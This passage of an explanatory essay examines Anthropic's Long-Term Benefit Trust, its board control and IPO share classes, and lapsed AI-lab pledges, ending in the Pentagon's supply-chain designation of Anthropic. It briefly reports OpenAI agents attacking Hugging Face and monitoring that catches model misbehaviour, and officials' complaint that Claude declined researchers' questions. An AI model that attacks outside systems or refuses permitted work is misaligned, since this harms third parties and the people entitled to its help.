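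The trustees may also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed the arrangement, describe these terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

Anthropic must warn the trustees before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the certificate: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning doesn't let the trustees veto a plan, so if they dislike one, they have to work through the directors.

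In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson emphasized these limits in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 share prospectus. But the trustees choose most of the board, and the board can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the trustees could bring about his dismissal if the directors they chose agreed. They can't order it, because every director also owes duties to the stockholders. If those directors refused, the trustees could only replace them with others who might agree.

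### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the five original trustees after a search that lasted a year:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

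Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly reconsider whether to keep them. Short terms also make it easy to drop an awkward trustee quietly, though only the other trustees can do it.

By October 2026, Shah, who chairs the Trust, was the only one of the original five trustees left. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty. Christiano has joined the OpenAI committee that can halt a release.

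The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. That may matter less than it seems, because a former central banker has probably had more practice than most safety researchers at resisting pressure from rich companies. He would need help to judge the quality of a technical report on a dangerous model, but the Trust could use its right to ask for resources to get that help.

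### Who can enforce or change the agreement

The trust agreement lets two kinds of party enforce it, Anthropic and groups of its stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't give the percentage or the period. Neither Anthropic nor its stockholders have much reason to sue trustees who do nothing, a concern raised in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift. Anthropic also has no nonprofit parent, so the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI don't have the same leverage over it.

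The power to amend matters more. The drafters describe three ways to materially change the Trust or its rights. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders. They can also agree on changes with the directors, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board, presumably because after that they would in effect be negotiating with their own appointees. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees.

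Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe". It said publicly in 2023 that it wanted to be able to correct a mistake, because the Trust was an experiment and few such designs work the first time. The majority needed to use it would rise as the trustees gained power, since by then there would be more experience and more at stake.

The only numbers come from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a weak source because an AI model checks its entries against documents. It gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T and certain non-voting shares, rising to 85% from November 2025. In both periods, an alternative route depended partly on the founders' shares. The increase fits what Anthropic had promised, but the site is no substitute for the certificate's wording.

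Changing the certificate also required the board's approval. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who has followed the Trust closely, found that an earlier version required at least 75% of the directors to approve any amendment affecting the Trust. On a board of seven, six directors would have to agree, so any two of the trustees' four could block a change. On a board of six, five would have to agree, so the trustees' three could still block it. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the Trust a great deal of protection if the change had to go through the certificate. The trust agreement was a separate document and might be easier to change.

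loops went through the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trustees. Turning Class T shares into ordinary ones required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Since Anthropic had said that stockholders could act without the trustees, loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

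### The promised majority and the actual one

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has compared the promise with the appointments, takes the deadline to be September 2027, which would mean Anthropic met it 17 months early.

The trustees didn't have a board majority in practice until April 2026, 17 months after they became entitled to one. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) gave the timetable then in force, which entitled them to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, enough for a majority of the five-member board.

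| Date | Seats the trustees could fill | Directors they had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 of 5 | None announced |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| 14 April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| End of May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan |
| 7 October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan |

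Kreps runs the software company Confluent, Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the Trump White House, and Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Anthropic didn't announce who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that it was the Trust, because the other seats are accounted for. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held the two seats that the ordinary stockholders elected. Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat.

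After Narasimhan's appointment, the directors chosen by the trustees outnumbered the others four to three. Kreps left in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors on each side. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote.

Suppose the trustees' three directors wanted to delay a new model for more tests and the other three, including Amodei, did not. Amodei would break the tie against the delay, so the trustees' directors could win only by persuading one of the others. If the board tied on a motion to dismiss Amodei, he would almost certainly have a conflict of interest, so nobody would break the tie and the motion would fail.

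The trustees lost their majority through a vacancy that they could have filled. Five months after Kreps left they hadn't filled it, and no appointment has been confirmed since. Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the trustees' directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That wording is compatible with a continuing vacancy, because four of the seven authorized seats belong to the Trust whether or not all four are filled.

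A company preparing to go public has good reasons to choose a director carefully, and the trustees were also replacing some of their own members. But delaying the appointment favors the chief executive, who has the casting vote.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

The prospectus set out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
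| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The Trust now holds one Class T share instead of 1,000, after a reverse split in September that didn't change its powers. The main change is the new Class F, a single share held by Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however much new stock Anthropic issues. The founders use it to elect all the directors whom the trustees don't choose.

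Amodei can't direct the Class F share alone. The seven founders each have one vote in the company, and a majority decides how to cast the share, although some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore control the vote. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

Control could become more concentrated if founders leave, because each remaining founder keeps one vote. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters.

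Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company but hold 50.1% of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists individual holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. According to Lichtenberg, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote.

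Anthropic told investors that giving its founders control through a "Founder LLC" was meant to protect its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and reports its warning that the structure may produce decisions that hurt the share price. Such warnings also protect Anthropic, because investors who were told in advance will find it hard to complain that it misled them.

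The Trust's position changed little. Its right to elect a majority of the board has no expiry date and remained in place when Anthropic could have been tempted to weaken it. This right also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts the board from some of the usual requirements for independent committees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee. An arrangement meant to keep the board independent of management has therefore made it easier for a manager to sit on that committee. The trustees can still elect whomever they like to their four seats.

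The founders' share will end eventually. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the main trigger is having fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, so control would last at least 540 days, or about a year and a half, after the founders fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

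The Trust would then have more power over the company than any other single party. Class A holders would elect the remaining directors, but the board would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so an outside investor would need several years to replace those directors. The directors chosen by the trustees would remain a majority throughout.

### Whether the founders and employees can overrule the Trust

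Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". If he is right, the trustees ultimately answer to the people whose work they oversee.

On the cover page of its prospectus, Anthropic states that employees' Class E shares will vote "only on certain limited matters" but doesn't list them there. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these as votes on "specified protections". The Trust's powers are an obvious candidate for such protection. If they are covered, the founders couldn't change the Trust without the employees' approval, and Mowshowitz's point would be that both groups are inside the company.

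On a different reading, the employees' vote protects something else, and weakening the Trust requires the trustees' consent or a larger majority. The certificate that loops examined in October gives this reading some support because it required the trustees' consent to convert their shares, but Anthropic changed its certificate again for the listing. Libnanews reports only that the Trust's stock has its own conditions for amendment. The exact vote needed and the dispute about founders and employees both remain unsettled.

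Under most versions, if the founders' share counts toward the supermajority, outside investors can't change the Trust without the founders, because all the Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would also need allies. If the reported 85% threshold had survived, they would have needed 34.9 points beyond their own 50.1, or about 70% of the Class A vote (34.9 ÷ 49.9). The founders and many employees hold some of those Class A shares.

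### What outsiders can read, and when they can sue

In 2024, Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. On 7 October 2026 it was still secret, as was a separate "Voting Agreement" that refers to the Trust and might restrict which directors the trustees can elect. loops thought Anthropic might publish both for its stock market listing, since companies that go public must file many of their important contracts. No report has confirmed that it did.

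This secrecy is hard to justify. Disclosing the percentage of stockholders who can dissolve the Trust would reveal nothing about Anthropic's technology, and every investor and employee has an interest in knowing that figure. Anthropic can reasonably keep other things from competitors, such as the information that trustees receive about its models. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic benefited from the vagueness because the terms would make the Trust look weak. He later read the certificate and found less to worry about than he had feared, calling this "a small positive update".

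Anthropic's listing widened one right to sue. Stockholders now need $2 million in stock, instead of 2% of the company, to sue over the directors' balancing duty. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, 2% was $30 billion. Thousands of investors probably hold enough stock to meet the new threshold. A listing would make the same change at OpenAI.

Those investors can sue Anthropic's directors under a test that strongly favors directors. They can't use this right to sue trustees who neglect the Trust's purpose. For that, they would need to qualify under the trust agreement, which requires an undisclosed minimum stake and holding period, so anyone who bought at the listing would presumably have to wait. Investors who think the directors care too much about the mission can also use the new right, and may be more likely to.

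### What the trustees have done so far

The trustees are publicly known to have used their powers only to make appointments. No public record shows that they have removed a director, blocked a decision or overruled the chief executive. Before Anthropic releases a new model, they receive the company's reports on what the model can do and how it is safeguarded, so they may have influenced some decisions privately.

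The clearest occasion to test the trustees was the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on the safeguards that more capable models need. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version that dropped an earlier commitment to pause development. Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to this policy, but its board approves them. *The Trust*, an anonymous essay, compares this date with 14 April, when directors chosen by the trustees became a majority of the board, seven weeks too late to decide the change.

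The trustees might not have used it. Nobody has published the advice they gave, and they may have thought the new version was better. If they did object, the board went ahead anyway, since it only had to consult them. By then they had been entitled to choose a majority of the board for 15 months. If they had filled their seats when they first could, directors they had chosen would have made the decision.

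The promise that the Trust would elect a majority of the board was *kept*. Anthropic let the trustees complete that majority in the months before a listing, when a company that answered only to investors would have been easier to sell. The Trust's power to resist management is *untested*. When the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three others, the trustees could have used that power only by filling the empty seat, or if one of the others, such as the investors' representative, had voted with the Trust's directors.

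### The case for a Trust that can be ended

Stein-Perlman's original argument was that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish it, and the details were secret. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his post, the possibility alone might keep trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. Trustees who expect to be overruled have a reason not to oppose stockholders, and outsiders could not distinguish this from agreement.

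Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper compares Anthropic with OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, instead consider Anthropic's the better model because a supermajority of its investors can terminate the Trust, according to Fortune (2026). They don't claim that this model resolves the conflict between mission and profit. They object to guardians whom nobody can remove, such as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's.

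The argument's strongest point is that the alternative might be hard to fund. Investors who fear a guardian they can't remove can refuse to invest, or can spend years trying to get around it, as Unilever did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its listing, with the Trust in place throughout. This fits the theory, though investors may have cared more about Anthropic's growth than about a clause they expected never to need.

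Stein-Perlman's argument is strongest in the situations the Trust is meant for. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the Trust to concern itself with extreme events, not everyday business. If the trustees thought a finished model was too dangerous to release and a competitor was about to release a similar one, delay might cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees would be most useful then, but it would also be easiest to assemble a supermajority against them.

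Both arguments leave out timing. If the directors elected by the trustees already held a majority of the board, the trustees could act before anyone could remove them. Those directors could delay the model at a single meeting, whereas a listed company needs weeks to organize a stockholder vote, and the vote would be public. The other stockholders would have to explain why they were abolishing a safety body during a dispute about safety. Trustees who can be removed can therefore win a short dispute, or at least make it public, even if they would lose a long one. Without a majority already in place, the trustees would first have to elect another director, or their directors would have to win over one of the others.

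They might also lose before any legal process could finish, as OpenAI's directors did after they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors that this couldn't happen at his company, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's directors owe duties to stockholders, unlike OpenAI's at that time, so they are less likely to act so abruptly. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see the same thing happening at Anthropic.

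The listing has made Fried and Reiter's theory fit the Trust less well. They praise an arrangement in which investors can remove the guardian, but Anthropic's investors probably now need the founders' support to do so. If the founders side with the trustees, the public stockholders can't remove the trustees, which is the same problem as at Ben & Jerry's. If the founders oppose the trustees, the trustees face the managers they are supposed to check.

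The founders' motives are the best reason to think this will work out. They chose to write the Trust into the company, they have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and the 50.1% protects them from investors who want them to hurry. But the founders also run the company, so they would be judging the trustees' objections to their own decisions. A founder who sincerely believed that Anthropic had to stay ahead of less careful rivals could vote against the trustees for the sake of the mission.

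The *Harvard Law Review* chapter expected suppliers and employees to put the most pressure on a company like Anthropic. Amazon and Google, as suppliers, hold shares without votes, which limits what they can do as stockholders. But Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, which gives its suppliers other ways to influence it. If Mowshowitz is right about employees' voting power, then in a dispute over a dangerous model, thousands of staff could decide whether to overrule trustees who had just made the employees' shares less valuable.

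## Pledges that no outsider could enforce

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who neglect the company's mission, but nobody outside the labs has a comparable power to enforce most of the labs' promises. Between 2023 and 2026, four of these promises became difficult to keep. OpenAI had promised computing power for safety research, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but all three promises lapsed. Anthropic kept the fourth, refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons even after the government blacklisted it.

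The three pledges that lapsed were unilateral. A state could have sued over a pledge that misled people when the company made it, but a company that openly changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The cases differ in who wanted the promise kept, who could see it being broken, and what the company had to give up to keep it.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team and solve the problem within four years. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.)

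OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge was for 20. If it then used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over the pledge's four years (100 + 200 + 400 + 800), and the pledge would be 1.3% of that. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources", which was a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

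*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it received far less than even the smaller amount. The team got its computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. One of the six said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

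Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, and Goldman (2024) reported that the team's work would move into the company's broader research.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that AI safety should rely more on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theories about systems that didn't exist yet. This is a respectable position, since nobody in 2023 could experiment on a superintelligent machine. It explains why OpenAI might have preferred other safety research, but not why the company promised the compute and then turned down the team's requests.

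OpenAI has never accepted that it broke the promise. In July 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the senators that the company would continue to uphold it, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV (2024).

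The original announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI had said that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If ordinary product testing counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the new version of the pledge without doing any research on controlling superhuman AI.

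Two years later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The figure matches the 2023 pledge by coincidence. Monitoring catches misbehavior by OpenAI's current systems, while the pledge was for finding ways to control much stronger ones. But the monitoring would easily fit Altman's description of the pledge.

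The researchers on the team wanted OpenAI to keep the promise and could see that it wasn't, but they risked a lot by speaking out. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticized the company or mentioned the clause. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. The company has since told the senators that it won't enforce such agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

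Some of those researchers might also have had a legal claim. OpenAI's announcement was also a job advertisement, so a scientist who turned down a better offer because of the promised compute could have argued that they reasonably relied on the promise and were worse off as a result. A court would most likely have awarded them lost pay rather than ordered OpenAI to provide the compute.

OpenAI technically has until July 2027 to supply the compute, and it could still claim to have done so, since it has published no figures that would let anyone check. But the pledge as people understood it in 2023 lapsed when OpenAI closed the team without having given it the resources. The executives who refused the requests had products that needed the same chips, and refusing caused them no loss they could measure.

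### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

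The phrase "principal purpose" left Google a lot of room to interpret its pledge. The phrase clearly covers a missile guidance system, but arguably not an image-recognition service that Google sells to everyone and an army uses to choose targets, because most customers use the service for something else. Even Maven might have been allowed, since its software picked out objects in video for human analysts to examine.

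The promise had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked certifications for some of the work, so it might have lost anyway. The Pentagon canceled that contract in 2021. In December 2022, while the weapons pledge was still in force, it made Google one of four companies that could compete for work under a successor worth up to $9 billion.

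In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who had once made a ban on military use a condition of Google's purchase of DeepMind, explained the change in a post with James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They wrote that democracies should win that competition, and that companies sharing democratic values should help governments with national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

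Their first argument is persuasive. A list of forbidden applications suits a company that builds each system for one job, but it fits a model like Gemini badly because customers can use the same model for almost any job. Many people had also changed their minds about weapons work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But neither point required Google to drop every limit. It could have kept a ban on weapons that select and fire on targets without a human decision, and still have sold Gemini to the armies of democratic countries for everything else.

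The new wording also makes a breach harder to identify. Anyone who knows the facts can tell whether Google has built a weapon, but whether its oversight was "appropriate" is a matter of opinion, and Google makes that judgment itself.

Only the employees who had obtained the promise were in a position to defend it, and by 2025 they had less power over Google than in 2018. The company had a much larger military business, its rivals were selling to the same customers, and tens of thousands of people had lost jobs across the technology industry. Google dropped the list six years and eight months after making the pledge. Fourteen months later, it signed the classified contract that allows Pentagon use for "any lawful government purpose". The contract did not break the pledge, because Google had already rewritten it. Under the old principles, staff could at least have cited Google's own rule against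 the contract.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise than the other two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements. Scaling means training larger and more capable models.

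If tests showed that a new model could seriously help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put the next level's safeguards in place, such as filters that block such requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. If those weren't ready, it couldn't release the model, and in some cases it would have to stop training more powerful ones. Anthropic argued that the rule gave it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because it couldn't carry on without solving them.

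In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, although it wasn't certain that the model required them. The safeguards cost money, and their filters annoyed some customers by blocking harmless questions. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The old standard may have been too strict. The episode shows how a company that writes its own rule can comply with it by changing either its conduct or the rule.

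Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy. On 24 February 2026, after consulting the Trust, its board adopted version 3.0, which no longer contained the general commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, Anthropic instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

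Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while the rest carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best systems. Anthropic also said that a single company could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help.

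The argument depends on how far ahead the careful company is. If its rivals are six weeks behind and it pauses for six months, a rival with weaker safeguards releases an equally dangerous model six weeks later. Meanwhile, the careful company loses customers and perhaps its best researchers. If its rivals are two years behind, the same pause delays the danger by six months and does the company relatively little harm. A rule that considers the lead is more sensible than one that ignores it, at least for a company that really is more careful than the others.

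That condition is difficult because every lab can believe it applies to itself. OpenAI's 2018 charter, Google's case for helping democracies and Anthropic's new policy all rest partly on the idea that someone worse would otherwise develop powerful AI first. If every company reasons this way, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it wasn't clearly ahead of them. By its own account, the main change by 2026 was that it had become less hopeful that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. That hope had been reasonable, but the original pledge wasn't conditional on it. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause only when others agreed to, or only when it had a long lead, the public would have known how little to rely on the promise.

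The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic judges its own lead. Three labs are trading places at the top of the rankings, so any one of them will seldom have a significant lead. Since Anthropic may go ahead whenever the race is close, its promise now applies only when it is easiest to keep.

Dario Amodei has called for regulation that would cover every American company building the most capable models, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Such a rule would answer the objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States, and companies would no longer make the decision themselves. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge, and it asks the government to impose a restraint that the company found too burdensome to impose on itself.

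Events in 2026 made the old promise look less decisive. OpenAI paused some of its training that August, though no published rule clearly required it to. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. By the end of the month Anthropic had changed course a little, saying in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were responding to accidents involving their own models, and such accidents may be a stronger motive than any policy document.

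Anthropic's pause commitment lapsed. The company changed it openly, through the procedure in its policy, and gave its reasons, which is better than how OpenAI handled its compute pledge. But nobody with an interest in the old rule had to agree to the change, and outsiders can't tell whether that rule would soon have forced the company to stop.

### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

A week after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the Pentagon punished it for keeping a different promise. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and in July it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. In September it insisted on access to the models for "all lawful uses".

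The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the account of the talks that Anthropic gave in its court filing. By that account, the company agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei defended those two in a public statement in February 2026. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule that out.

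The department had serious reasons too. An elected government, answerable to courts and voters, normally decides which lawful operations its forces carry out without asking a software supplier. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence officials gave the court. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if such a refusal or objection came during a battle.

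On 3 March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, determined under two separate laws that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, but even a fraction of that loss would far exceed the $200 million contract.

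#### Why a contract term didn't work as a contract term should

These limits resemble the enforceable promises described at the start, because Anthropic had put them into the terms under which the Pentagon used Claude. But they restricted the Pentagon, and Anthropic held the right to enforce them. The Pentagon was pressing to remove them, so if Anthropic had given in, the two sides would have signed new terms.

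Larch, the imaginary lab, would have needed its cloud company's permission to sell to an army, whereas Anthropic needed no one's permission. The contract allowed Anthropic to refuse a change, but it had to have its own reason to do so.

Anthropic might also have struggled to detect a breach. The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If Anthropic can't reach the deployed model, it probably can't see how officers use the model either. Much of the practical protection would then come from training Claude to decline certain requests, which was part of what the department objected to.

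#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, because the laws send disputes to different places.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
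| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it followed the failed contract talks |
| Outcome | Unlawful, with a permanent injunction (27 August 2026) | Upheld (25 September 2026) |

The difference between the statutes decided the second case. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the items before it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They held that a supplier manipulates a product by arranging or controlling it, whatever its motives. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026),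 the way Anthropic trained Claude counted as manipulation because it could constrain military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice.

The majority also accepted that the department had skipped steps it owed Anthropic before the designation, but called the error harmless. It reasoned that Anthropic got to reply and that its answers hadn't changed Hegseth's mind. That is weak evidence that a hearing wouldn't have mattered, because an official who has already announced his decision has good reason to stick to it.

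The two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same events. The department acted after Anthropic had refused the terms and publicly criticized the government's position, so the timing fits either explanation. The appeals court's version is at least plausible, since the refusal alone would have annoyed the department. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere. Hegseth also stopped other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work, which is harder to explain as a response to a failed negotiation.

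The California victory gives Anthropic limited relief because the FASCSA designation survived. Contractors aren't automatically required to remove Claude, but they must if a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

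The full court may agree to rehear this case, though full courts rarely do. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks rehearing is more likely than usual, because of the dissent and the conflict with the California decision. The designation remained in force as of 20 November.

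#### What keeping the promise may cost the next company

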